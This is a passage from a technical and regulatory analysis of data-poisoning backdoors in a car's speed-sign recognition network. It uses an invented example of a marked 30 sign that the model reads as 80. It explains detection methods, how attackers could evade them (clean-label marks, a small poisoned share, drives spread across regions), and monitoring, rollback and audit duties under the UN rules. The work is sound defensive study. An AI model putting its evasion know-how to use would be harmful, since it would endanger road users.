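Robustness tests measure how well the model recognises signs that are dirty, snow-covered, partly hidden or marked with stickers. Makers run them because such signs are common, but with a small change the tests can also reveal a backdoor. For example, engineers could combine ten shapes, ten colours, 20 positions and five sizes into 10,000 different marks, and paste each mark on 100 pictures covering 30 signs. A processor that handles 1,000 images a second would take about 17 minutes to process the resulting one million images.

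The engineers must check the result for each mark separately. If one mark makes the model read every 30 as an 80 and the other 9,999 have no effect, average accuracy falls by only 0.01 percentage points. Some marks will fool even a clean model, since a dark patch in the right place makes a 3 look like an 8. The engineers should look more closely at marks that fool only the new version, because a mark that fools both versions points to an ordinary weakness.

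The engineers may not need to find the exact mark. The backdoor that Shuai and colleagues planted also responded to riders in the wrong colour, with a failure rate of 25% compared with 12.5% for the clean model. Testing each model on about 150 scenes would usually be enough to show such a difference. But the attackers can choose something outside the 10,000 combinations, such as a bent post or a second sign below the first.

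### Reconstructing the trigger

Engineers can also let the computer look for the mark. They search for the smallest patch that makes the model change its answer from 30 to 80. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method of this kind, minimises

average of ℓ(f(x′), 80) + λ · |m|, with x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · d,

where x is a clean picture of a sign, m is a mask that determines which pixels to replace, d is the replacement pattern and λ sets the penalty for a large mask. The engineers repeat the search for the other answers. A clean model usually needs a large patch to change an answer, whereas a backdoor provides a shortcut, so an unusually small patch is suspicious.

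Neural Cleanse normally searches for a patch that works on signs of every kind. The mark in the example may work only on signs with a limit of 30, so the engineers would have to search each ordered pair of limits separately. Twelve speed limits would require 132 searches. If the patch sizes follow a normal distribution and the alarm threshold is two standard deviations below the average, a clean model produces about three false alarms per quarter.

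The 30 and 80 speed limit signs are the most important pair to check here and the hardest to judge. Closing the open side of a 3 turns it into an 8, so a small patch on the sign can make even a clean model read 30 as 80. The backdoor's patch may be no smaller. Comparing the patches for the old and new models helps, but attackers who know the method can choose a large, faint mark or one that works only together with a second feature.

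### Internal activations and outlying training samples

Other methods check for traces of the attack in the network's activations, the numbers each layer produces when the model processes an image. The model labels both an ordinary 80 sign and a marked 30 sign as 80, but it uses the digits in the first case and the mark in the second, so the activations may differ. Activation clustering splits the training images that share a label into two groups by their activations. An unusually small, separate group may consist of marked images.

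A related method, spectral signatures, gives each image a score,

s_i = (v · (h_i − h̄))²,

where h_i is the image's list of activations, h̄ is the average for all images with that label, and v is the direction in which the activations vary most. The maker then inspects or removes the images with the highest scores.

Both methods work better when the attackers have supplied a large share of the images. Suppose 100,000 training images have the label 80, so the 400 staged ones are a share ε of 0.4%. If their activations lie a distance D from the rest, they add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance. To match the variance from an ordinary difference, such as that between day and night, D must be about 16 times the standard deviation due to that difference. With a share of 5%, less than five times would be enough. At 0.4%, the highest scores may belong to pictures taken at night rather than to the staged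 ones.

Attackers who know about these checks can also drive past some of the marked signs at 30. Those images have both the mark and the correct label, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart but probably also weakens the backdoor.

### Models trained on different parts of the data

The maker can divide the fleet images into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and run each model on the other nine parts. If all 400 staged images are in one part, the nine models trained on the other parts have not learned the exception, so they classify the marked signs as 30, which contradicts the labels.

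The maker must divide the images by region. If it divides them at random, each part gets about 40 staged images, the same 0.02% as before, and all ten models may learn the exception and agree with the false labels. Attackers can defeat a division by region if they stage drives in many regions, but that takes more travel and people. All ten models must also start from weights that the maker trusts, since a backdoor in the starting weights would be in all of them.

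Ordinary labelling errors make the results harder to interpret. If the labelling rule is wrong for 2% of images, the ten models' predictions will differ from about 40,000 labels in addition to the 400. As with the comparison of versions, the maker should first check images labelled 80 that the models classify as 30.

### Evidence from driving models, and the cost of each check

Experiments on driving models suggest that automated data checks can miss most of the poisoned data. The automated reviewer that Liao and colleagues tried flagged only 6% of the images with cones. At that rate, it would flag 24 of the 400 staged images. If it also flagged 1% of the clean images, it would raise about 20,000 false alarms, and only one in 834 flagged images would come from the attackers.

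A detection rate measured on another company's lane model is weak evidence of the rate for this maker's sign reader. The maker can measure its own rate by planting backdoors in trial models, as suggested earlier for the risk rating. If its checks find 60 of 100 planted backdoors, the true detection rate for marks of that kind is probably between 50% and 70%. It should run the same checks on clean models to count false alarms. In a second round, the people who design the marks should know how the checks work, because a real attacker may know too.

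The table gives the approximate work per quarter in the example, assuming one processor that reads 1,000 images a second and a person who needs five seconds per image.

| Check | Work per quarter | Likely result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Independent set of 100,000 images | 139 hours of labelling, less if reused | Probably no marked sign |
| 100,000 fleet images, relabelled by people | 139 hours of labelling | About 20 errors with the same mark |
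| Old and new model on all fleet images | 67 minutes of computing, 50 minutes of review | 400 staged images among 600 |
| 10,000 marks on 100 signs | 17 minutes of computing per model | Depends on whether a tested mark resembles the real one |
| Trigger reconstruction for 132 pairs | About 11 hours of computing per model | Doubtful, because 3 and 8 look alike |
| Activations of all training images | 33 minutes of computing, plus review | Doubtful at a share of 0.4% |
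| Ten models on ten regions | About one extra training run, plus 5 hours of computing and the review | Good if the attackers stayed in one region |

None of this is expensive for a company with 500,000 cars on the road. Labelling costs the most, and the maker could reduce that cost by relabelling only the signs that the new model classifies as 80.

### Paragraph 7.3.6 of R155

Paragraph 7.3.6 requires the maker to perform "appropriate and sufficient testing" before type approval to verify that its security measures are effective. It does not require testing of the model itself. If the maker has listed poisoned fleet data as a risk and introduced a check against it, it must test that check, for instance by adding 400 marked images to a copy of the training set and seeing whether the check finds them. If the maker never listed the risk, it has no measure to test, and the paragraph does not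 require it to search for planted faults.

The testing duty in paragraph 7.3.6 ends with type approval. Paragraph 7.2.2.2(e) partly covers the period afterwards, because it requires the CSMS, which continues after approval, to include processes for testing the cyber security of a vehicle type. An authority could reasonably ask how those processes deal with a model that changes every quarter, but R155 does not specify how often the maker must test or what the tests must include.

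Each retraining makes earlier tests of the model outdated, so a maker that relies on them has to test every release. A maker that relies on testing the data check instead can justify testing once a year, because the results stay valid until the check or the attackers' methods change.

### The safety case under UN Regulation No. 185

According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), UN Regulation No. 185 starts at level 3, where the driver may look away but must take over on request. It therefore does not apply to the sign reader in the example. The relevant tests are in No. 171, and the text published by the EU has annexes on physical tests and on the credibility of virtual tests. If a maker later used the same sign reader in an automated system, No. 185 would require a more complete argument.

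The safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. For a sign reader, the claim might be that the car exceeds the speed limit because of a misread sign no more often than a careful driver would. The argument would be the reasons the tests represent real roads, and the evidence would be the test results. The approval authority reviews the safety case and audits whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

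The regulation has few fixed thresholds. Japan's representative told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft of the twin regulation under the 1998 agreement, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, sets no quantitative performance requirements, but authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or further tests.

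The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained that the draft of the twin regulation gives no benchmark for "sufficient" validation and no guidance on how many scenarios are enough, and warned of an infinite test space. The complaint is partly valid for backdoors, because nobody can test every mark that might trigger one. An authority could still ask the maker which marks it tried and what share of planted backdoors its checks found.

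UN News (2026) reported that test environments, including virtual tools, must also meet strict credibility criteria. These criteria mainly concern whether a simulator behaves like the real road, though the Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. A test set with labels from the attackers' own driving is a different problem, since the images are real and only the labels are wrong. An authority would have a better basis for objecting to such a test set under its power to judge whether evidence is suitable.

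The safety case also needs an independent review, but the draft did not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, argued that without meaningful independent evaluation, safety cases could become a documentation exercise. A reviewer from another department who looks at the images is more useful against poisoned data than an outside reviewer who accepts the manufacturer's labels. The authority can also choose to run its own confirmatory tests, but these would include the mark only by chance.

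Whether No. 185 calls for a search for planted faults therefore depends on what counts as reasonably foreseeable. There is a fairly strong case for including them, because a draft UN reference document on AI in vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, names data poisoning among the risks of data management. The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles also support including them. In the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), critical scenarios include unexpected conditions with an exceptionally low probability, and false detection is an example of a hazard that can arise without a system fault. The argument that deliberate attacks belong under R155 would be a weak reason to leave them out of the safety case, because the car would exceed the limit whether or not the fault was planted.

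A guidance document on interpreting No. 185 and the matching Global Technical Regulation went to WP.29 in November 2026 and covers test environments and the structure of the safety case, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WP.29 may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Neither GlobalAutoRegs summary mentions training data. In October 2026 Japan proposed discussing end-to-end systems, in which one network performs the whole driving task, because their decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce. Such a network need not output a speed limit, so a maker could not simply list the signs whose reading changed from 30 to 80 and would have to compare how the car drives before and after retraining.

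### Repeating the tests after each retraining

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a descriptive document on AI in vehicle safety systems, retraining produces a new version of the system, which must be validated, verified and assessed again before the maker sends it out under R156. The document does not specify which tests the maker must repeat or mention searching for backdoors.

Consumer Reports similarly reads the draft of the twin regulation as requiring the maker to have processes that keep its safety claims valid as updates change the system. Under that reading, a claim based on tests of the eighth release does not automatically cover the ninth. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, by contrast, fears that extensive documentation will slow down makers that improve their systems continuously.

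Companies and researchers in the Mod2SDV research project are trying to reduce this work by developing an automatic analysis of which safety verifications remain valid after a software change and which tests need repeating (idw, *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles*, 2026). This approach suits software with separate modules. After a network is retrained, the analysis could show that the brakes need no new test, but any earlier result on reading signs is in doubt because the weights have changed.

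### When the tests are clean and the data are doubtful

Suppose a reviewer has found four 30 signs labelled 80 in a 1% sample of the training images, all with an odd mark, and the new model has passed every test. Four in 1% suggests about 400 in the whole set, with a plausible range from 110 to 1,020. The release manager has to decide how much the clean tests are worth. If P is the probability of a working backdoor before the tests and T is the share of backdoors that the tests find, the probability after a clean result is

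P · (1 − T) / (1 − P · T).

If P is 10% and T is 60%, a clean result lowers the probability of a backdoor to 4.3%. If the maker has run only an accuracy test that would find one backdoor in ten, a clean result lowers it only to 9.1%.

The manager could release the model anyway, perhaps to a small share of the fleet first. That would limit the number of cars affected, but those cars may never pass a marked sign and reveal the problem. A rule outside the network would help more. If the assistance function ignored any speed limit far above the one on the map, the manager could release the new model with less risk, though the function would make some errors where the map is out of date.

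Delaying the release also means more misread signs, because the old model's accuracy is half a percentage point lower. If each of the 500,000 cars reads 20 signs a day, the old model makes 50,000 more errors a day than the new one. Most of these errors are harmless, and none happens at a place an attacker chose, so a delay of a week or two is easy to defend, though a delay of a year is not.

The best choice is usually to retrain the model. The maker can remove every image whose label came from the driver's speed and exceeds the old model's reading by 30 km/h or more. If that removes 3,000 images, the maker loses 0.15% of the data, including some new signs that the old model misread. People can review the removed images in about four hours and put the good ones back with correct labels. Retraining must start from the eighth release, since the ninth may already contain the exception. If the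 maker was already deriving labels from driving when it trained the eighth, it must start from an earlier release.

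## Detecting and withdrawing a corrupted update in the field

If the ninth release passes its tests and reaches the cars, the maker can catch the fault only by noticing it on the road. R155 requires the maker to monitor its cars for as long as any are in use, but most security monitoring looks for break-ins, and the corrupted sign reader doesn't involve one.

### Monitoring, response and reporting under R155

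In UNECE's consolidated text of Regulation 155, paragraph 7.2.2.2(g) requires processes to monitor for, detect and respond to attacks, threats and vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must also reassess whether its protections still work against new threats, so a new paper on poisoning lane detectors is relevant, as is an alarm from a car.

The monitoring must be continual and include vehicles after first registration (7.2.2.4). The maker must be able to detect attacks "from vehicle data and vehicle logs" while respecting drivers' privacy, especially their consent. If a driver refuses to share data, the maker may be able to update the car but learn very little about how the new model behaves in it. Paragraph 7.3.7 also requires the maker to build measures into the vehicle type that detect and prevent attacks, support the maker's monitoring, and provide forensic data for analysing attacks.

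R155 requires the maker to mitigate, "within a reasonable timeframe", threats that require a response (7.2.2.3), but it does not define that timeframe. At least once a year, "or more frequently if relevant", the maker reports the results of its monitoring to the authority or its Technical Service and confirms that its protections are still effective (7.4.1). The authority or Technical Service verifies the report and can require the maker to fix a protection that no longer works. If the report or the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the CSMS certificate (7.4.2).

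Under clause 8 of ISO/SAE 21434, the maker collects information from chosen sources and uses predefined triggers to pick out what is relevant to its cars. It evaluates each relevant event for signs of a weakness, then analyses whether an attacker could exploit it. If the maker decides that none could, it must record why. Clause 13 requires an incident response plan that covers remedies, responsibilities, communication and the criteria for closing the incident.

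| R155 | ISO/SAE 21434 | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Continual monitoring, 7.2.2.2(g) and 7.2.2.4 | Monitoring, clause 8 | Compare readings of the same sign across cars and releases |
| Detection, 7.2.2.2(g) | Event evaluation, clause 8 | Look at clips of a sign that changed from 30 to 80 |
| Forensic capability, 7.3.7(c) | Vulnerability analysis, clause 8 | Test the mark on other signs and search the training data for it |
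| Mitigation in a reasonable timeframe, 7.2.2.3 | Vulnerability management, clause 8, and incident response, clause 13 | Stop the rollout and replace the model |
| Reporting, 7.4 | Communication plan, clause 13 | Inform the authority and the drivers |

### What a misread sign looks like in a car's logs

An intrusion detection system monitors the messages between a car's computers and raises an alarm if a message arrives too often, comes from the wrong computer or contains an impossible value. When the corrupted model misreads a marked sign, the camera computer sends a speed limit of 80 at the usual rate and in the usual format. This message is the same as the one it sends when the car passes a real 80 sign, so nothing in it triggers an alarm.

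The fleet's overall error rate is not much help either. At 20 signs per car, the 500,000 cars read ten million signs a day and, at 97.5% accuracy, get 250,000 wrong. Suppose the attackers mark a 30 sign outside a school, and 40 of the maker's cars pass it each day. If all 40 misread it, the error rate rises from 2.5% to 2.5004%.

The fault is much easier to see if the maker groups the readings by individual sign. If five in 100,000 readings normally confuse a 30 with an 80, the fleet produces about 500 such errors a day, scattered over many roads. Forty errors at one sign would stand out, especially if the eighth release had read it correctly. A scratched or half-covered sign could produce a similar cluster, so a person would still have to look at a picture of the sign.

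For this comparison, each car has to record the sign's location, the reading, the model version and preferably the limit on the map. R155 does not list the data a car must log, and a typical security log of failed logins and rejected updates would contain none of these items. The maker can reduce the privacy problem by collecting the readings without the car's identity, since it only needs to count them.

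The retraining loop may already collect better evidence, because the upload rule selects clips in which the model and the driver disagree. These clips go to the perception team, which may treat them as difficult examples, correct the labels and retrain on them without telling the security team. The maker should therefore count the clips as a monitoring source under clause 8 and define a trigger, such as ten disagreements at one sign within a week of a new release.

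After a crash, a log entry of 80 does not show investigators whether the model misread the sign or somebody had put up the wrong one, and the attackers may have removed the mark before anyone inspects it. Only a stored image would show which happened. A new UN working group on event data recorders, which store data around a crash, was due to meet for the first time on 30 November 2026. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the group's draft mandate lists more sensitive triggering and additional data but does not mention camera images.

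### Crash reports under UN Regulation No. 171

The assistance function in the example has its own monitoring rules. UNECE's original text of Regulation No. 171 requires a programme that collects evidence of the system's safety in service "to the extent feasible". The maker must notify the authority as soon as practical of any safety-critical occurrence it learns of, if the system was on at the time or within the previous five seconds. The maker must then investigate whether the system was involved and report the result. If the system was likely one of the causes, the report must include any planned remedy.

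An event is a safety-critical occurrence only if it involves a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical assistance or sets off an airbag or similar protection. If 40 cars a day accelerate outside a school and every driver brakes in time, the maker does not have to report it under this rule.

The yearly report is broader, but the backdoor would make drivers appear slightly more law-abiding in it. The maker must give the percentage of distance driven with the driver's set speed above the limit that the system has determined. A driver who sets 50 in a 30 zone normally adds to this figure, but not if the model reads the sign as 80. The report must also distinguish between versions of the system if significant changes affect the reported information. A maker that regards its quarterly retraining as insignificant could therefore combine four models in one set of figures.

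Crash counts are difficult to compare even when each release is counted separately. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses the US order that requires makers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance and automated driving systems. Reports may be incomplete or duplicated, and a system that drives further has more opportunities to crash. If the ninth release had three crashes and the eighth had one, the ninth would still have the lower crash rate if it had driven ten times as far.

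If a crash leads to a remedy, the approval authority that hears of it must inform the others. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171*, WP.29 has since voted 41 to 0 to adopt guidance on exchanging incident information through DETA, a UN database for approval authorities. Authorities could then connect two crashes at similarly marked signs in different countries, if someone had noted the marks.

The second series of amendments to UN Regulation No. 171 covers speed limit assistance and requires reporting of safety-critical occurrences, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026). When China asked about the safety of the earlier versions, the chair of GRVA replied in January 2026 that the group would welcome safety data from all delegations.

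### Earlier warnings under UN Regulation No. 185

Once in force, No. 185 will require closer monitoring of automated driving systems. Consumer Reports (2026) describes three levels of reporting in the draft twin regulation under the 1998 agreement: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on broader trends. According to Sidley, the maker must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use the results to revise its hazard analysis.

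*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this kind of monitoring should give early warning when a system stops behaving like the one that passed its approval tests, including after an over-the-air update. Whether it would reveal a backdoor early depends on what the maker measures.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on indicators that could reveal danger before a crash. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Time to collision scored 0.832. Both indicators would look normal for a car doing 80 past a school on an empty road until a child stepped out. *EvoEye* (2026) argues more generally that monitors with fixed rules of this kind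 are limited to known patterns of conflict, and instead combines internal signals from several parts of the driving system. For a sign reader, a simple version of this would be to compare the speed limit the camera reads with the one on the map.

### What a staged rollout catches

Suppose the maker sends the ninth release to 5,000 randomly chosen cars and waits two weeks before updating the other 495,000. The first group reads about 1.4 million signs in that time.

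This is a good test for ordinary faults. The maker would soon learn if the file failed to install on some cars, or if the model ran too slowly or crashed in cold weather. About 600 of the 5,000 cars would have the older camera. If their error rate rose from 2.5% to 5%, they would make about 8,400 errors instead of 4,200, and many of the extra errors would show up as conflicts with the map. At that point, the fault would have affected only 600 cars instead of 60,000.

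A clean result usually also puts a limit on the error rate. If a certain error never occurs in 1.4 million independent readings, the maker can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one in 470,000. But this holds only if the next two weeks resemble the last two. That is reasonable for dirt and low sun, which appear at a fairly steady rate, but attackers choose when the marks appear. If they wait until the whole fleet has the model, the first stage will run without a fault however long it lasts.

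Careless attackers might leave the mark on the 20 signs they used for the staged drives. With 60 passes per sign in a quarter, as assumed earlier, the first-stage cars would between them pass marked signs about twice in two weeks. They would probably misread the sign both times, but the maker would have to find those two errors among 35,000 ordinary ones. An attacker whose own car is in the first stage could also check on private land that the mark works.

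The maker can learn more from these 5,000 cars by running the eighth release in the background and logging each sign on which the two models disagree. The maker should continue this after the full release, when the attackers are more likely to act. If 1% of the fleet runs both models, one of these cars would pass the school sign every two or three days. The cars need enough computing power for two models, and the method fails if the eighth release has the same backdoor.

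### Separating poisoning from an ordinary error

Once the maker has found a cluster of misreadings at the school, it can investigate the cause in an afternoon. Engineers edit the mark out of the uploaded pictures and add it to 100 clean pictures of other signs showing a speed limit of 30. If the model reads 30 without the mark and 80 with it, the mark is causing the misreadings, rather than dirt or bad light.

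They then run the same pictures through the eighth release. If it reads the marked signs correctly, the fault probably came with the latest retraining. If both releases fail, either the earlier one is corrupted too or somebody has found a natural weakness in an uncorrupted model. Searching the training data helps decide between these explanations. Finding four hundred marked 30 signs labelled 80, with all the labels derived from drivers' speed, would be strong evidence of poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the search would instead find the mark on genuine 80 signs.

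Even then, the cause may be innocent. Suppose a road authority puts the same inspection sticker on every 30 speed-limit sign along a bypass where most people drive at 80. The labelling rule would produce the same false labels, and the network could learn the same exception. Intent matters to the police and affects whether the maker calls the event an attack, but the model is equally dangerous either way, so the maker should withdraw it before establishing intent.

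The maker's public warning should advise drivers not to rely on the speed-limit function, but it should not describe the mark, because others could copy it. The authority needs the full details, but the UN rules set no firm deadline for providing them if nobody has been hurt. No. 171 requires prompt notification only after a serious collision, and R155's "more frequently if relevant" does not specify a number of days. The EU's vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, is stricter and requires a maker to inform the authorities immediately if its vehicles present a serious risk. A sign reader that mistakes 30 for 80 outside schools very likely presents such a risk.

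### Returning to an earlier model

The maker can stop the rollout simply by no longer offering the ninth release, which protects cars that have not installed it. For cars that already have it, the quickest protection may be to ignore any camera reading above the limit on the map, or to switch off the speed-limit function. If the maker does this by changing a configuration parameter, the change is itself an update under R156.

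Returning cars to the eighth release also counts as an update. The 2021 text of R156 requires a car to restore the previous version, or enter a safe state, after an update has failed or been interrupted. The ninth release installed correctly, so this provision doesn't apply. The maker has to prepare a new package, assess its effect on the approvals, check its compatibility with the target cars and complete the usual record. It must also inform the vehicle's user before the installation. Much of the assessment is easy because the maker has assessed the same weights before, but there is more work if the ninth release came with new code that expects a different network, or with a new function that would disappear.

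R155 lists the downgrading of a car's software as a threat (row 6.3), but a release counter that prevents it would also stop the maker from restoring the old weights unless it reissued them under a higher release number. The maker should rehearse reissuing them before an emergency, because an exception that lets cars accept old packages would also help attackers.

The eighth release may have the same backdoor as the ninth. If the attackers spread their drives over two quarters, both training sets contain marked signs. Now that the maker knows the mark, it can run every earlier release on the 400 images and choose the latest one that still classifies the signs as 30. This shows that the chosen release is free of this backdoor, but the attackers may have planted another, so the maker should also check the other uploads from the cars that supplied the 400 images.

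Because the eighth release is less accurate, the maker should use it only while retraining the model without the suspect images, starting from weights that predate them. The maker should keep the removed images in a separate, locked archive, as far as customers' consent allows, because they are the main evidence of the attack. Now that the mark is known, the maker can also add correctly labelled examples of marked signs to the training data and include the mark in its tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures of automated driving systems.

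### Two recalls over the air

Tesla's recall report 21V-846 to NHTSA shows how quickly a maker can replace a faulty version. On 23 October 2021, Tesla began sending customers version 10.3 of Full Self-Driving Beta, a driver-assistance system. A communication fault between two processors could make cars give false collision warnings or brake without cause. Drivers complained the next day, and within hours Tesla halted the update and began returning cars to version 10.2. It released a corrected version on 25 October, and by 29 October all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had it.

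The decision can take much longer when the fault is a matter of judgement, as in recall 23V-085, which covered 362,758 Tesla cars with the same system. Among other faults, the system could respond insufficiently to changes in posted speed limits. NHTSA asked Tesla for a recall on 25 January 2023. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis, but after several meetings it agreed to the recall on 7 February and provided the remedy over the air.

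The maker in the example could probably deliver a replacement as quickly as Tesla did in 2021. Sending an 80-megabyte model to 500,000 cars takes 40 terabytes of data, which is not much for a company that collects video from the same fleet. Some cars would be offline in underground garages or abroad, and some owners would postpone the installation. Drivers could notice the 2021 fault because their cars braked, and thousands of them could report it. But a driver who notices the wrong limit outside the school will probably correct the speed and forget about it. Meeting the "reasonable timeframe" in R155 for a backdoor therefore depends much more on how soon the maker looks at the readings from one sign than on how fast it can send the replacement.

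### Cars whose support has ended

Under ISO/SAE 21434, a company can end cybersecurity support for a product that customers still use, and Clause 14 requires a procedure for telling them. R155 does not provide for an end date for support, since its post-production phase lasts as long as any vehicle of the type is in use. Where R155 applies, a maker therefore can't end its monitoring duties by notifying its customers.

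The duty becomes harder to enforce as vehicles age. The authority must keep the approval documents for at least ten years after production ends, but a car from the last year of production may well be on the road for twenty. Withdrawing the approval for a type no longer in production does the maker little harm. Withdrawing the CSMS certificate is a more serious threat, because the maker's current types may depend on it, but it has no effect on a company that has gone out of business.

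R155 also does not require the maker to keep improving an old model. Suppose the 60,000 cars with the older camera receive no release after the ninth, because later networks are too large for their computer. Two years later, the maker finds the mark while investigating release 17. It sends the newer cars a clean model within a week, but for the older ones it would need a training program, test images and signing keys for hardware its engineers no longer work on, as well as a mobile network the cars can still use. If any of these is missing, the owners have to take their cars to a workshop, and many will not do so.

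The maker can prepare for this while it still supports the cars. It can choose the last release more cautiously, for example by training it without labels derived from driving. It can also store a second, older model that fits the same computer. A speed cap taken from the map also helps, though less each year as the map goes out of date. If no trustworthy model remains, the maker can switch off the speed-limit function, provided it built in a way to do so before the connection ended.

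## What auditors check, and the proposals to add rules for AI

An approval authority mainly audits processes and rarely sees a retrained model. Its auditors might notice the corrupted sign reader in the invented example, depending on which questions they ask and which records they open. Several governments think auditors need new guidance or rules for AI, and WP.29 was discussing their proposals in late 2026.

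### Documents, a site visit and a few repeated tests

Italy's transport ministry describes such an audit in *UN Regulation No. 155: Methods and criteria* (2022). For a CSMS, the authority appoints a team with a chair, a cybersecurity expert and an expert on management systems. The team spends up to six days reviewing the maker's documents, up to five preparing, and up to five at the maker's site. There they can read documents that are too confidential to send and see whether staff follow the written processes. Including the report and the paperwork, the audit takes at most 21 days.

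During the certificate's three years, the authority carries out a surveillance audit at least every twelve months, and renewal repeats the whole process. Audi's *Automotive Security* (2025) describes the same schedule, with technical services carrying out the audits for the authorities. It attributes the yearly audits to R155, but the regulation does not require them. Audi got its first certificate in 2021 from SNCH, Luxembourg's certification body, which shows that a German maker does not have to use the German authority.

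For the vehicle type, the Italian Technical Service reads the risk assessment and the maker's test results, then chooses some physical tests to repeat under its supervision. It has up to two days for these tests, out of 17 days for the whole assessment.

Authorities audit a SUMS in much the same way. In the Netherlands, the vehicle authority RDW or a technical service it designates carries out the audit, and RDW then issues the certificate, according to RDW's *Software updates*. India has a newer published method, ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), under which a maker can show compliance through documents, a presentation or an audit, in a format agreed with the test agency beforehand. ICAT's companion manual on cyber security is also from 2024, but ICAT based it partly on Japanese manuals from January 2021, so its recent date is weak evidence that it covers trained models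 well.

Italy's requirements for auditors do not mention machine learning either. The cybersecurity expert needs a master's degree in engineering or architecture, five years in a Technical Service and a 40-hour course on R155 and ISO/SAE 21434. However, the Technical Service normally brings in outside experts for the vehicle tests, and one of them could be a specialist in neural networks.

### How a maker can pass with weak answers

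The Italian team gives the maker 2, 1 or 0 points for each of 14 CSMS requirements. The maker fails if it gets a 0 on any requirement. Otherwise, it passes if its average is at least 1.7, must make corrections and face a further audit if the average is between 1.4 and 1.7, and fails if the average is lower.

Suppose a maker scores 1 on four requirements and 2 on the other ten:

M = (4 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 14 = 1.71

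The maker passes even if its four weak answers are on identifying risks, testing, keeping the risk assessment current and managing suppliers, the requirements that matter most for fleet retraining. A certificate therefore doesn't show that a maker handles any of them well.

A 0 on any one requirement would stop the certificate, so it matters where auditors draw the line between 0 and 1. For each requirement, the Italian ministry lists signs that a maker has not fulfilled it. For keeping the risk assessment current, it lists only one sign, the absence of any process that requires an update. A maker with a written procedure could therefore avoid the 0 even if it never applied the procedure to retraining. The test for paragraph 7.2.2.2(e), on security testing, is stricter. A maker does not fulfil that paragraph if it assumes that its cars are secure "because there have been no known problems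 to date". This would rule out arguing that a fleet is secure because nobody has yet reported a poisoned model in a production fleet.

### Questions an auditor can already ask about retraining

Auditors can already ask about fleet data under the current rules. The table lists questions that fit existing paragraphs, with the evidence that would answer each.

| Paragraph | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
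| R155, 7.2.2.2(b) | How could a customer influence the next model? | Risk-assessment entries for staged drives, forged uploads and altered labels, or a written reason for leaving one out |
| R155, 7.2.2.2(f) | When did the labelling rule last change, and when did the risk assessment? | The dated history of both |
| R155, 7.2.2.5 | Who can change a label, including at subcontractors? | Contracts, a list of accounts and the log for one changed label |
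| R155, 7.2.2.2(e) | How often do the data checks find planted images? | Trial results, including the misses |
| R155, 7.2.2.2(g) and 7.2.2.4 | Who looks at a sign that many cars misread? | One such case, followed from the first clip to a decision |
| R155, 7.2.2.3 | How quickly could the maker withdraw a model? | A timed rehearsal |
| R156, 7.1.1.8 and 7.1.1.9 | With which earlier models did the maker compare this one? | The list of images whose reading changed |
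| R156, 7.1.3.3 | Who labelled the test images, and had they seen the rule's answers? | The labellers' instructions and a sample of their work |

The question about dates is probably the easiest to ask and the hardest to evade. According to the Italian criteria, a maker should reassess its risks after significant events, such as the replacement of a system, and take account of technical changes and new information on threats. A maker can argue that routine retraining replaces nothing, but it can't easily argue this about the quarterly retraining in which it began to derive labels from driving. If it didn't update its risk assessment until a year later, it released four models under an outdated assessment.

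For suppliers, the criteria accept certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, or TISAX, the car industry's assessment scheme. Such a certificate is good evidence that a labelling firm keeps outsiders out of its systems, but it provides little assurance about employees whose job is to correct labels. The auditor could pick one label changed from 30 to 80 in the last quarter and ask the firm to show who changed it, who confirmed the change and what the picture shows.

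The criteria for a CSMS audit include processes relevant to the security of the vehicle type, and labelling is one of these because it determines how the car reads signs. A maker may still object that its labelling servers are outside the audit, since the criteria do not cover all of a company's information security. Under the Italian method, the auditors and the maker agree which sites to visit, so the auditors should ask for the one where people work on the labels.

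### Looking at the pictures

Auditors can also trace one release back to its training data. Checking a random sample of images rarely finds staged ones. If 400 of 2,000,000 images are staged, a random sample of 100 has only a 2% chance of containing at least one.

A better request is for images whose label came from the driver's speed and is at least 30 km/h above the previous model's reading. If all 400 staged images are among the assumed 3,000 that fit this description, a sample of 20 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The auditor would see a sign that plainly shows 30 but is labeled 80, and could ask why. The maker may need a day to produce the 20 images, but the auditor can look through them in less than two minutes. If the maker cannot produce them, the auditor has learned something about its records. This selection would not expose a clean-label attack.

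Between audits, the Italian authority relies on the maker to report substantial modifications to its CSMS. The authority then decides, within about a month, whether the certificate is still valid or the maker needs a renewal audit. An authority could announce that it counts a new source of labels as a substantial modification, at least where the CSMS covers the training data.

### The WP.29 group on artificial intelligence

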